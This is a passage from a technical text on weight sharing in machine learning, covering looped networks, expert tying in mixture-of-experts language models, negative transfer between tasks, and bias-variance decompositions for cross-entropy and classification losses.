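A looped network takes tying across layers to its limit. It applies one block of layers T times, and the output of each pass is the input of the next. Tian and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets*, compare looped networks with untied ones that have the same number of weights, P. The function to learn has d inputs and smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true and the fitted distribution of outcomes, which behaves like squared error for regression with bell-curve noise and bounded predictions. With a = 2s/d, they prove that the worst-case risk of a looped network is at most of order

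(log(ePT)/(PT))ᵃ + P(log(en) + T log(eP))/n

The first term is the approximation error, which falls as the number of loops T rises. The second is the estimation error, and it grows with T even though the number of weights stays the same. For an untied network with P weights, the worst-case risk of any estimator is at least of order

(P² log(eP))⁻ᵃ

With a fixed number of weights, the untied network has an error that no amount of data can remove, while the looped network can run more loops as the sample size n grows. If the number of loops T grows like n^(d/(2s+d)), ignoring logarithms, the looped network's risk falls like n^(−2s/(2s+d)). For s = 2 and d = 4, 100 times as much data would require ten times as many loops and cut the risk to a tenth.

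Loops improve the approximation because repeating a block can produce complicated functions from very few weights. A block needs only a few weights to compute a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying the block twice gives two peaks, and applying it ten times gives 512. Tian and Shen's construction also encodes a description of the target function in the values of the weights, and the loops decode it piece by piece.

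The estimation term grows for the same reason. In the formula for linear tying, a weight adds the same variance however often the network uses it. But in a loop, each pass acts on the result of the one before, so a small error in a weight can build up. For example, multiplying a number by w ten times gives a result about 10 per cent too high if w is 1.01 instead of 1. Ignoring logarithms, both terms of the bound depend on P and T only through the product PT, as if the network had PT separate weights in a standard analysis of smooth functions. The loops reduce the number of weights that must be stored, but the bound does not show that they reduce the number of examples needed.

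Untied networks with no limit on the number of weights can reach the same rate as tied ones, up to logarithms, and no estimator can reach a faster one. According to Tian and Shen, an untied network needs a number of weights that grows at least like n^(d/(4s+2d)) to reach this rate. The gain from tying is therefore very different here from that of a shared filter, which lowers the variance without adding approximation error when the same filter suits every position.

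The comparison also has little bearing on large language models. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the looped network's approximation term falls below the untied network's floor only when T exceeds roughly P. A language model has millions or billions of weights but usually repeats a block at most a few dozen times. The theorem also assumes that training nearly maximises the likelihood over all looped networks of the given size, which gradient descent may not do when the weights have to encode a function so precisely.

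### Memory and accuracy in language models

Language models offer a practical test of weight sharing. A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss lower by 0.01 means the model typically gave the right token about 1 per cent more probability.

Looping whole blocks reduces accuracy at equal compute. *SympFormer* (2026) compares an ordinary Transformer of eight separate blocks with one that runs through two blocks four times. Both run eight blocks' worth of computation and take almost the same GPU time to train. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the loss was 1.79 for separate blocks and 1.99 for the loop. On web text, it was 4.51 for separate blocks and 4.80 for the loop. The loop typically gave the right token 18 per cent less probability on the stories and 26 per cent less on the web text.

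At an equal number of weights, looped models look much better. *Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Ouro models of 2025, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, matched ordinary Transformers with 4 and 8 billion after training on 7.7 trillion tokens. Another looped model, Parcae, matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion weights using only 770 million. Looped models use each stored weight several times per token, so they save memory but not compute. In the Ouro team's tests with artificial facts, looping helped models combine facts, but looped and ordinary models both memorised about two bits per weight. Looping therefore did not increase the information held in each weight, as Tian and Shen's construction does.

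Sharing only part of each layer avoids most of the loss in accuracy. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which the feed-forward step consists of many separate modules, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. The experts take up most of the memory, so sharing them across layers saves memory while leaving the compute per token unchanged.

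Jaggi tested which weights can be tied across layers in a 32-layer model with 488 million weights and a loss of 3.432. Limiting the middle 28 layers to four different sets of experts, while the first two and last two layers kept their own, removed 302 million weights and raised the loss by 0.037. The resulting model still did better than an ordinary Transformer also with 186 million weights, whose loss was 0.128 above that of the full model. Tying the attention weights in the same pattern removed only another 25 million and raised the loss by a further 0.043, so the middle layers apparently need different attention far more than different experts. Tying the routers as well made no difference. Tying the first and last layers too added about 0.10 to the loss.

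Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UniPool*, go further and let every layer choose from one pool of experts. Each layer keeps its own router. In their main version, all layers share the pool only for the first 2,000 training steps, about 3 per cent of the total. An algorithm then assigns each expert to one layer according to how often the layers chose it, and after that the layers share nothing. The two models in each row of the table below use the same compute per token in the experts, and losses are comparable only within a row.

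| Sharing pattern | Weights, separate and shared | Loss, separate | Loss, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts tied in groups of four layers (Jaggi) | 523 million and 296 million | 3.119 | 3.171 |
| The same, with four times as many experts in the tied layers | 523 million each | 3.119 | 3.089 |
| Experts tied in groups of four layers, larger model (Jaggi) | 7.12 billion and 3.50 billion | 2.820 | 2.825 |
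| The same, with twice as many experts in the tied layers | 7.12 billion and 4.71 billion | 2.820 | 2.812 |
| Permanent pool with half as many experts (Huang and colleagues) | half as many expert weights | 1.798 | 1.791 |
| Pool for the first 2,000 steps only (Huang and colleagues) | about equal | 1.632 | 1.607 |

Sharing weights saves a lot of memory. It halved the number of weights in Jaggi's larger model without reducing accuracy, which was 47.5 per cent on a set of six multiple-choice tests, compared with 47.4 per cent for the original. The model with shared weights also trained 24 per cent faster because it had fewer weights to load, update and send between processors.

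Tying alone did not improve accuracy in Jaggi's experiments. It raised the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 in three small models and left it about the same in the large one. If tying had removed a lot of variance from the separate experts, it would have lowered the loss. Tying did the least harm in the large model, as the variance argument would predict, because that model saw only about two training tokens per weight, compared with 20 or more for the small ones. But the models also differed in size and architecture, so this is weak evidence. To improve accuracy, Jaggi had to use the saved weights for additional experts, which lowered the loss by about 0.03 in the small models.

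Huang and colleagues gained accuracy with the same number of experts, reducing the loss by 0.024 to 0.037 at five model sizes. On the largest model, with 1.5 billion active weights, the average score on seven tests rose from 47.5 to 48.5 per cent. Their controls on the smallest model show where the gain came from:

- With separate experts the loss was 1.932. Three patterns of sharing between layers that they fixed in advance gave between 1.926 and 1.941, so those patterns made little difference.
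- A pool that stayed open throughout training gave 1.903, and so did one that closed after 2,000 steps.
- When the pool closed after 2,000 steps but a random draw decided which layer got which expert, the loss was 1.917, which is half the gain.

Three runs of the same model typically differed by about 0.002, so chance does not explain these gaps. A pool that closes early does as well as a permanent one, so the gain does not depend on several layers continuing to estimate the same weights together. About half of the gain comes from choosing which expert suits which layer. The rest comes from the period of open access, when experts learn from the tokens of many layers. Pooled data or an easier start to the optimisation may have helped during that period, but the controls do not separate their effects.

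## When does sharing make predictions worse?

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, compared six separate text-classification networks, one per task, with a single network that had a shared body and six output layers. Sharing raised accuracy on four of the tasks but lowered it on the other two, from 91.5 to 89.5 per cent for telling subjective sentences from objective ones and from 85.7 to 78.7 per cent for sorting questions by type. These two drops are examples of negative transfer, in which adding data from another task (the source) makes predictions on the task of interest (the target) worse than training on the target's data alone. If the extra data help, the transfer is positive.

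The pooling criterion for the ten cities compared prediction errors averaged over all the cities, and pooling can lower that average while raising the error for one city. An agent who sells flats only in Lyon needs to know whether sales data from Marseille will improve the forecasts for Lyon.

### One source and one target

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, give an exact answer for linear models. The source task has n₁ examples and true coefficients θ₁. The target task has n₂ examples, more than the number of inputs d, and true coefficients θ₂. Both have noise variance σ². The tasks use hard parameter sharing with one shared feature, which each task multiplies by its own output weight. (With two shared features, each task could use its own.) If the common part of θ₁ and θ₂ is large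 compared with their difference and the noise, the two output weights are nearly equal, and the network is almost equivalent to one least squares fit to all n₁ + n₂ examples.

Let S₁ = X₁ᵀX₁ and S₂ = X₂ᵀX₂ for the two sets of training inputs, and let Σ₂ be the covariance of the target's inputs. The excess risk on the target is the sum of

variance = σ² Tr[Σ₂(S₁ + S₂)⁻¹]

squared bias = ‖Σ₂^½ (S₁ + S₂)⁻¹ S₁ (θ₁ − θ₂)‖²

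where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. S₁ and S₂ measure how well the training inputs cover each direction. The variance is the usual one for least squares, except that the source's coverage adds to the target's, and more coverage can only lower it. In the bias, (S₁ + S₂)⁻¹S₁ is the source's share of the total coverage. On average, the joint fit lies that share of the way from the target's true coefficients to the source's. Σ₂ then converts this error in the coefficients into an error in predictions for the target. Compared with fitting the target alone, sharing therefore always lowers the variance and always adds bias unless the coefficients agree.

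In the fixed orthonormal design the matrices reduce to the numbers n₁ and n₂, and the excess risk is

σ²d/(n₁ + n₂) + (n₁/(n₁ + n₂))² Δ²

with Δ² = ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². Comparing this with σ²d/n₂ for the target alone, sharing helps exactly when

Δ² < σ²d/n₁ + σ²d/n₂

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two separate estimates. With equal sample sizes, the condition becomes the earlier Δ² < 2V. As the source sample grows, the limit on Δ² falls towards σ²d/n₂, half its value at equal sample sizes, because the source dominates the pooled estimate. The agent in Lyon can therefore accept a few sales from a rather different city, but should be stricter about a city with a hundred times as many.

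### Three regimes

With random inputs there is also a distance beyond which not even the first source example helps. Yang and colleagues build each task's coefficients from a list that both tasks share and a random list of its own, whose squares sum to μ² on average. The squared distance between the tasks then averages 2μ². For Gaussian inputs with the same covariance in both tasks, many dimensions and n₂ of at least 3d, they prove that:

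- if 2μ² is at most σ²d/(n₂ − d), source data help in any amount;
- if 2μ² lies between σ²d/(n₂ − d) and σ²n₂/(n₂ − d), they help up to a certain number of examples and hurt beyond it;
- if 2μ² is at least σ²n₂/(n₂ − d), they hurt in any amount.

The lower limit is the excess risk of fitting the target alone. With unlimited source data, the joint fit becomes the source's own formula, whose excess risk on the target is 2μ², so sharing then helps only if 2μ² is below this limit. The upper limit adds σ², which makes it the expected test error of the target-only fit. A single source example lowers that error only if 2μ² is below the upper limit. Because its outcome follows the source's coefficients, the example deviates from the target's formula with variance 2μ² on top of the ordinary noise, and least squares still gives it full weight.

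In the example that Yang and colleagues simulate, d = 100, n₂ = 300 and σ = 1/2. The target alone has an excess risk of 0.25 × 100/200 = 0.125. Source data therefore always help when μ is below 0.25 and always hurt when it is above about 0.43. Their formula gives these excess risks on the target:

| Source examples n₁ | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.35 | μ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
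| 100 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| 300 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.172 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.169 | 0.266 |
| 3,000 | 0.074 | 0.157 | 0.211 | 0.344 |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.405 |

At μ = 0.3, the error is lowest with about 200 source examples, and sharing stops helping at about 840. At μ = 0.35, sharing stops helping at about 320. At μ = 0.2, sharing always gives a lower error than using the target data alone, but the error still rises slowly after reaching its minimum at about 700 source examples. The simulated errors match the formula closely.

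More data can hurt here because the fit weights source and target examples equally. Giving source examples a small weight avoids this. For a small weight, the variance falls in proportion to the weight, while the squared bias grows only with its square, so some positive weight always lowers the expected error, just as a small penalty does in ridge regression. Yang and colleagues tested a weighted joint fit with a ridge penalty, choosing both settings on separate validation data, with 50 inputs and 100 examples per task. It had a lower error than least squares on the target, ridge regression on the target, and a weighted average of the two tasks' separately fitted coefficients. Averaging does worse than a joint fit because each separate fit is close to having too few examples for least squares. For identical tasks with σ² = 0.25, one separate fit has an excess risk of 0.25, the average of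 two has 0.125, and the joint fit has 0.083.

They also treat M tasks that have the same inputs and n examples each. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1 and the tasks' differences follow no common pattern, a model with k shared features has an average excess risk of about

(1 − k/M)μ² + (k/M)σ²d/(n − d)

when k is less than M. Each additional feature removes the same amount of bias and adds the same amount of variance, so the best choice is always at one end. One shared feature is best if μ² is below σ²d/(n − d), and separate fitting is best if it is above. A number of features in between pays only when the differences do have a pattern, as in the example of comfort and location.

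### Adding the source data in batches

A possible remedy in the middle regime is to add source data until they stop helping. Yang and colleagues divide the source data into batches and train on the target data plus one batch, then two, and so on. They stop when accuracy on the target's validation data falls, or when it reaches a preset level.

They tried this on six text datasets, including film reviews, customer reviews and questions sorted by type. Each network had a shared layer, of one of three common types, and a separate output layer for each dataset. With 1,000 target examples, accuracy on the target rose and then fell as they increased the source data from 100 to 3,000 examples, as in the linear model. Across the 15 pairs of datasets, the batch method matched the accuracy of ordinary training on all the data, using 30 to 35 per cent of the computation, depending on the type of network.

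Sharing saved computing time rather than improving accuracy. For the pairs, Yang and colleagues used the accuracy of a network trained on the target alone as the preset level, so training could stop as soon as sharing matched it. They measured that accuracy on the test data, which an ordinary user would not have.

### Same function, different inputs

If the two tasks have identical coefficients, the bias in the formula is zero whatever the inputs look like, and the joint fit never has a higher expected error than the target alone. The source's inputs still affect how much it helps. Take the example with 100 inputs and 300 target examples again, and suppose that half of the inputs have four times the mean square in the source that they have in the target, while the other half have a quarter of it. In a fixed design with uncorrelated inputs the excess risks are:

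| Source examples | Same inputs as the target | Different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| 3,000 | 0.0076 | 0.0129 |

A source whose inputs differ from the target's gives better predictions than a matching source when it is small, and worse predictions when it is large. Yang and colleagues prove for random inputs that the change happens when the source and target are the same size (n₁ = n₂), if the scale factors come in pairs such as 4 and 1/4. A small source benefits from the greater total variation, since 4 and 1/4 average more than 1. The extra variation hardly helps a large source, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the inputs it covers thinly. Most people who borrow data use a source much larger than the target, where matching inputs are close to the best.

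Differences in the inputs do more harm when the coefficients agree only approximately. Wu and colleagues constructed a target in which a tenth of the inputs varied 100 times as much as the rest. They then made two sources whose coefficients were identical to each other and had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the target's. The same tenth of the inputs varied most in one source, and a different tenth in the other. The matching source improved predictions on the target. The other made them worse at first and helped only once it had many more examples, because it contained little information about the coefficients that mattered most for the target.

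An angle of 16 degrees sounds small, but a list of coefficients can differ slightly overall and still differ on exactly the input that varies most. In the theorem of Wu and colleagues, the relevant measure is therefore

c = κ sin φ

where φ is the angle between the two lists and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest spread of the target's inputs across directions. If c is at most 1/3 and the source is large enough, the relative error of the target's fitted coefficients is at most 6c plus a term for the target's own noise. In the constructed example κ is about 100 and sin φ is 0.28, so c is 28, more than 80 times the limit. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so exceeding it does not prove that sharing will hurt. The number of source examples in the guarantee also grows with the fourth power of κ, which makes it more useful as a qualitative warning than as a rule for choosing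 data.

Their remedy, covariance alignment, gives each task a matrix of its own that transforms the inputs before they enter the shared layers. Training adjusts these matrices together with the output layers, and can thereby make the inputs of different tasks resemble each other. Wu and colleagues measured the gains in three settings:

- On five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, alignment raised the average score of BERT-Large, a 24-layer Transformer from Google, by 2.35 per cent. When they trained on pairs of tasks, it helped in seven of ten pairs.
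- In a smaller network trained first on film reviews and then on one of five other text tasks, it improved accuracy on four of the five, by up to 2.5 per cent.
- In joint training on all 15 pairs of the six text tasks, it improved accuracy for 13 pairs, by up to 4.1 per cent, and made the inputs more similar for all 15.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 target examples and found that the gain from alignment grew with the size of the source, reaching about 4 per cent when the source was three times as large as the target. This fits their prediction that mismatched inputs do the most harm when the source is large.

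It is less certain why alignment improves predictions. In a linear model with one shared feature, an unrestricted alignment matrix can turn that feature into any list of coefficients, so each task could fit its own data as if it shared nothing. Alignment therefore also loosens the sharing, and some of the improvement may come from this extra freedom.

Differences in noise can also cause negative transfer, even if the tasks have identical coefficients and inputs. With n examples per task and noise variances σ₁² for the source and σ₂² for the target, the joint fit has an excess risk of d(σ₁² + σ₂²)/(4n), compared with dσ₂²/n for the target alone, so it does worse when the source's noise variance is more than three times the target's. Wu and colleagues reduce the influence of noisy tasks by weighting each task according to how well it fits the main pattern the tasks share. On 112,120 chest X-rays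 labelled for 14 diseases, this raised the average AUC by 0.4 percentage points compared with equal weights. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. In ten pairs of diseases where they gave random labels to 20 per cent of the images for one disease, the average gain was 1.0 percentage points.

### Better steps, worse answers

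The predictions discussed so far were final outputs. In a network, a shared component usually computes an intermediate result that later layers use, and lower error in every part of the network does not guarantee lower error in its final output.

Sharing can make each part of a computation more accurate without making the total more accurate. Suppose a computation adds up ten quantities, each estimated from its own data with variance v. If the ten are really equal, one shared estimate has variance v/10. But the sum then contains the same error ten times, so its variance is 100 × v/10 = 10v, the same as with ten independent estimates.

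Sharing can also make the result worse, as Wang and colleagues show with a three-step computation that starts from zero. Step 1 adds θ₁, step 2 multiplies the result by −1/2 and adds θ₂, and step 3 multiplies by −2 and adds θ₃, so the final output is θ₁ − 2θ₂ + θ₃. The true values are 1/2, −1 and 1/2, so the correct output is 3. Each separate estimate has no bias and a variance of 1. Full pooling uses the average of the three estimates in every step.

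| | True value | Expected squared error, separate | Expected squared error, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Step 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Step 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Average of the steps | | 1 | 0.83 |
| Final output | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Sharing lowers the average error from 1 to 5/6 but raises the error of the final output from 6 to 9. With separate estimates, the noise in the output has variance 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. With a shared estimate, the three contributions cancel whatever its value, so the output is always 0 and the squared error is always 9. Sharing removes all the variance in the output, but it also removes the differences between the steps, and the answer depends only on those differences. It also makes the estimate for step 2 worse, and that step counts double in the output.

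Weighting the steps by their influence on the output does not help. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in both the pooling and the average, the weighted error of the steps is 15/16, still below 1, and the final error is still 9. Partial pooling does help, but the best amount depends on which error we want to minimize. The average error of the steps is lowest when the estimates move 57 per cent of the way to their mean, and the error of the output is lowest, at 3.6, when they move 40 per cent of the way.

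The reversal happens only when the differences between the true values fall within a certain range. If all three true values were 20 per cent smaller, full pooling would lower both errors, and if they were 20 per cent larger, it would raise both. Sharing can also increase the average error of the steps while reducing the error of the output. If the true values are 2, 0 and −2, the correct output is 0, and the shared estimate always gives exactly 0, although it triples the average error of the steps.

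Wang and colleagues work out when this cannot happen. They consider full pooling of estimates whose errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, in a computation that passes errors on linearly. Pooling keeps only the mean of the steps' values and discards the differences between them. Whatever the true values, every improvement in the steps' estimates carries over to the output if and only if the computation magnifies all of these differences by the same factor. The computation in the three-step example does not do this. A difference between steps 1 and 3 alone cancels in the output, but differences in the pattern 1, −2, 1 add up, and the true values follow that pattern.

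With two steps there is only one difference, so the condition holds as long as the output depends on that difference. With three or more steps and a single number as output, the condition always fails, because at least one pattern of differences has no effect on the output. If some other pattern does affect the output, then for some true values sharing improves the average step but worsens the answer, although it may improve both for the values that occur in practice. If no pattern affects the output, as when the output is the sum of ten quantities, pooling leaves the final error unchanged.

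Improving one estimate can also make a prediction worse if its errors offset those of another estimate. Suppose the output is the sum of two estimates with error variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1.5. The errors partly cancel, so the sum has an error variance of 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. If the second quantity is really 0 and a better method returns exactly 0, the error variance of the sum doubles to 4, because the second estimate no longer offsets the error in the first.

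### The test in small Transformers

To see whether trained networks behave like this, Wang and colleagues taught four-layer Transformers to carry out chains of four simple operations on the numbers 0 to 30, such as doubling and keeping the remainder after division by 31. They compared networks that used the same experts in every layer with networks that had separate experts for each layer. They measured the error on single steps when the network was given the correct previous result, and the error of the final answer when it had to continue from its own results.

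With only 64 training sequences, tying the experts lowered the single-step error by 3.49 to 7.72 percentage points, a statistically clear improvement for each of ten random starts. The final error rose or fell by less than 0.2 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

This is weaker evidence than the three-step calculation, because both kinds of network were close to guessing on the final answer. A network that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time gets eight in a row right less than once in 10,000 attempts. At 36 per cent, it does so about three times in 10,000, which is still too rare to notice when one in 31 answers is right by luck. The test therefore shows that a real improvement in single steps can have no visible effect on the final answer, but it does not show that sharing made later steps magnify the errors. With 96 to 192 training sequences, the final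 error changed more, but the direction depended on the random start.

With far more training, the difference disappeared because all the networks solved eight-step problems almost perfectly. Three networks with tied experts, three with separate experts and three without experts made one mistake in total on 294,912 of these problems. The tied networks had a third as many weights as the separate ones. On chains of 12 or 16 steps, about 97 per cent of the nine networks' answers were wrong.

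### Performing two tasks at the same time

The bias-variance decomposition measures error on one new example of one task, so it leaves out a problem that appears when a network has to perform several tasks at once with the same hidden units.

Sharing features can make predictions worse when a network processes several inputs at once. In the example where B = 1, sharing two features among ten cities cut the excess risk from 0.20 to about 0.06. If that network receives a flat in Lyon and a flat in Marseille together, both activate the same two hidden units, and in a linear network the activations add up. The Lyon output is then the prediction for the Lyon flat plus the Lyon weights applied to the Marseille flat's activations. If the cities' coefficients average zero, this extra term has a mean square of about 1, as large as the variation in price that the network is meant to predict. The excess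 risk rises from 0.06 to more than 1, which is worse than ignoring the flats' features altogether. Ten separate formulas, each with its own hidden units, could price ten flats at once and keep their excess risk of 0.20.

The network with shared features can avoid the interference by pricing one flat at a time, but this takes ten passes instead of one. Sharing therefore reduces the data needed but increases the computing time. Partial overlap gives an intermediate result, because two tasks interfere only through the features they both use, and they pool their data only for those features.

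Sharing weights does not by itself make simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. A convolutional network can apply the same filter at 100 positions at once without confusing them, because each position has its own activations. A Transformer likewise keeps separate activations for each token. A computer can also copy the weights and run as many tasks in parallel as its memory allows, but a brain cannot copy its connections this way. Shared representations are therefore one possible explanation for why people find it hard to do two demanding things at once.

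## Does the argument hold for classification and language-model losses?

Developers train most classifiers and language models on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, but often judge them by accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A language model is a classifier with one class for each possible next token. The derivation for squared error relied on expanding a square, so it does not apply directly to either measure. Cross-entropy has a similar decomposition that uses a different kind of average, but accuracy has none, and lower variance can make predictions less accurate.

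### Bregman divergences

Take any function G that curves upwards everywhere, draw its tangent at the prediction y, and follow the tangent to the true value t. The gap between the curve and the tangent at t is a Bregman divergence:

D(t, y) = G(t) − G(y) − G′(y)(t − y)

It is zero when the prediction is right and positive otherwise. With G(t) = t², it equals t² − y² − 2y(t − y) = (t − y)², the squared error. If t and y are probabilities of one of two classes, G(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) gives

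D(t, y) = t ln(t/y) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − y))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. When t is an observed label, 0 or 1, it reduces to the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability predicted for that label. Unlike squared error, it can change when the true and predicted probabilities are swapped. Predicting 0.99 when the truth is 0.5 gives a loss of 1.61, while predicting 0.5 when the truth is 0.99 gives a loss of 0.64.

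Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that every such loss splits into noise, bias and variance, a result already known in several forms. With f for the average outcome at some input and f̂ for the prediction learned from one training set,

E[D(y, f̂)] = E[D(y, f)] + D(f, f̃) + E[D(f̃, f̂)]

Here f̃ is the central prediction, the value with the smallest average divergence to the predictions from different training sets, so it satisfies G′(f̃) = E[G′(f̂)]. When E[D(t, f̂)] is expanded for a fixed value t, the only terms that contain t are G(t) and −t·E[G′(f̂)]. The difference between E[D(t, f̂)] and E[D(f̃, f̂)] is therefore G(t) − G(f̃) − G′(f̃)(t − f̃), which is D(t, f̃). The same argument separates the noise from the rest, again provided that the new example is independent of the training set.

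The condition on f̃ determines what to average. For squared error, G′(y) is 2y, so f̃ is the ordinary mean of the predictions. For cross-entropy with two classes, G′(y) is the logit, ln(y/(1 − y)), so f̃ comes from averaging the logits and converting the result back to a probability. With more classes, f̃ comes from averaging the log-probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to sum to one, as Heskes (2025) explains in *Bias-variance decompositions*. The raw outputs of a classifier's last layer, also called logits, equal the log-probabilities up to an additive constant for each input, so averaging them gives the same f̃. The noise term is the entropy of the label, which for a language model is the uncertainty about the next token given the preceding text.

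### Averaging logits or averaging probabilities

Suppose the agent in Lyon wants the chance that a flat sells within a month. Half of all possible training sets lead to a prediction of 0.8 and the other half to 0.6, a pair that Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, use in a proof. The logits are 1.386 and 0.405, and their mean, 0.896, corresponds to a probability of 0.710. The mean of the probabilities is 0.700. The expected cross-entropy depends on the true chance:

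| | True chance 0.9 | True chance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.3251 | 0.6730 |
| Bias | 0.1069 | 0.0277 |
| Variance | 0.0246 | 0.0246 |
| Total for a single model | 0.4566 | 0.7253 |
| Total after averaging logits | 0.4319 | 0.7007 |
| Total after averaging probabilities | 0.4414 | 0.6956 |

Averaging logits removes the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, so it gains 0.0246 whatever the true chance is. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of gain diversity, a measure of how much the models disagree that does not involve the label. Averaging probabilities also changes the bias, so it gains 0.0152 in one column and 0.0297 in the other. With two models and two classes, it never gives a prediction further from one half than averaging logits does, which helps when the models are too confident and hurts when they are too cautious.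 In the example, averaging probabilities is better than averaging logits if the true chance is below about 0.705.

Averaging the members' logits or probabilities never gives a higher loss than the members' average loss, even on a single example. *Beyond Interaction Capacity* (2026) proves this for averaged logits with two classes, and Gupta and colleagues note that the same is true of averaged probabilities.

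It is less clear whether averaging probabilities or averaging logits works better in practice. Gupta and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Both methods reduced variance by similar amounts, but averaging probabilities also lowered the bias, which gave it the lower cross-entropy. All the networks saw the same training images, so the measured variance leaves out the variance between training sets, and Gupta and colleagues prove that the measured bias is too high by exactly that amount. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for accuracy, in ensembles whose members each used only one type of input. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging probabilities was worst, though correcting each model's confidence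 before averaging closed part of the gap. This fits the idea that the better choice depends on how well the members' confidence matches their accuracy.

Pooling data lowers the variance between training sets, but published variance figures for language models can also refer to a different variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), for example, uses the KL version of the decomposition to measure what share of a model's errors is variance, where the variance comes from randomness when the model is used.

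### Pooling data under cross-entropy

Logistic regression is a linear model of the logit, so averaging the coefficients of several such models also averages their logits. The central prediction is therefore itself a logistic regression, and pooling works much as it did for linear models. *Information-Geometric Decomposition of Generalization Error in Unsupervised Learning* (Kim, 2026) proves a general version for models that learn a whole probability distribution. If the model family is closed under this kind of averaging, the excess KL error is the sum of three nonnegative terms: the error of the best model in the family, a bias from limited data, and the variance.

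Most neural networks are not in such a family. Kim shows that in models with hidden variables, the bias from limited data can be negative, because the average of the trained models may fit the truth better than any single model of that kind. Brown and Ali's regression stumps behaved the same way under squared error. Pooling also gives a network common parameters, which is different from averaging the outputs of separate networks. The guarantee in *Beyond Interaction Capacity* does not extend to averaged parameters.

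When errors are small, cross-entropy is close to a weighted squared error, because the divergence between a true probability t and a prediction y is about (t − y)²/(2y(1 − y)). If the tasks have similar probabilities, the weight is nearly the same for bias and variance and cancels when the two are compared, so full pooling still has lower error if B < V(1 − 1/M). For ten cities with 100 sales each and a chance near one half of selling within a month, V is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. Pooling then has lower error if the standard deviation of the true chances between cities is below about 4.7 percentage points.

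The approximation fails for rare outcomes, and the case for pooling becomes stronger. Suppose that one sale in 100 falls through. An agent with 100 sales has a 37 per cent chance of having seen none fall through. If the agent then predicts a probability of zero, the log loss is infinite when a sale falls through, while the same mistake adds only 0.0001 to the expected squared error. If ten identical cities pool their 1,000 sales, the chance of having seen none fall through drops to about 0.004 per cent.

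The decomposition assigns the infinite loss to bias, even though the observed frequency is right on average. A probability of zero has a logit of minus infinity, which makes the central prediction zero as well. Under cross-entropy, pooling identical tasks can therefore lower bias as well as variance. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but it regularly has to estimate small probabilities from few examples because almost every token is rare in almost every context.

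### Which losses split cleanly

Heskes calls a decomposition clean if the loss is the sum of three terms: a noise term that does not depend on the predictions, a variance term that does not depend on the labels, and a bias equal to the loss between the central label and the central prediction. He considers continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only when prediction and label agree. Among these, only Bregman divergences, or losses that become Bregman divergences after an invertible change of variables, can have a clean decomposition. Squared error, up to such a change, is the only one of them that is symmetric in prediction and label.

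Expected absolute error is not always the sum of bias and variance. Suppose three training sets lead to predictions of 0, 0 and 3. The central prediction is the median, 0, and the average distance from it, the variance, is 1. If the true value is 0, the bias is 0 and the expected error is 1, which equals bias plus variance. If the true value is 3, bias plus variance is 3 + 1 = 4, but the expected error is only 2. Heskes also points out that the losses with a clean decomposition are sensitive to outliers, so an analyst who picks a more robust loss loses the exact decomposition.

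The argument also does not cover accuracy. Wood and colleagues note that the many proposed decompositions of the error rate either are not a simple sum or have a variance that depends on the labels.

### When more variance means fewer mistakes

Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, keeps the definitions but accepts that the terms no longer simply add up. The main prediction for a case is the class the classifier picks most often across training sets, and the variance is the share of training sets that give a different class. With two classes and no noise, the error rate on a case equals the variance if the main prediction is right, and one minus the variance if it is wrong.

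Suppose a two-class classifier gets a case wrong after 60 per cent of training sets. The main prediction is wrong, the variance is 0.4 and the error rate is 0.6. A classifier with the same main prediction and no variance would always be wrong. If 70 per cent of cases are always right and the other 30 per cent are like this one, the error rate is 18 per cent. A majority vote among classifiers trained on many training sets removes the variance and raises the error rate to 30 per cent. If the main prediction is right for 90 per cent of cases and the variance is 0.2 everywhere, the same vote lowers the error rate from 26 to 10 per cent. With more than two classes, variance helps less on a case with a wrong main prediction, because only some of the predictions that differ from the main one are correct.

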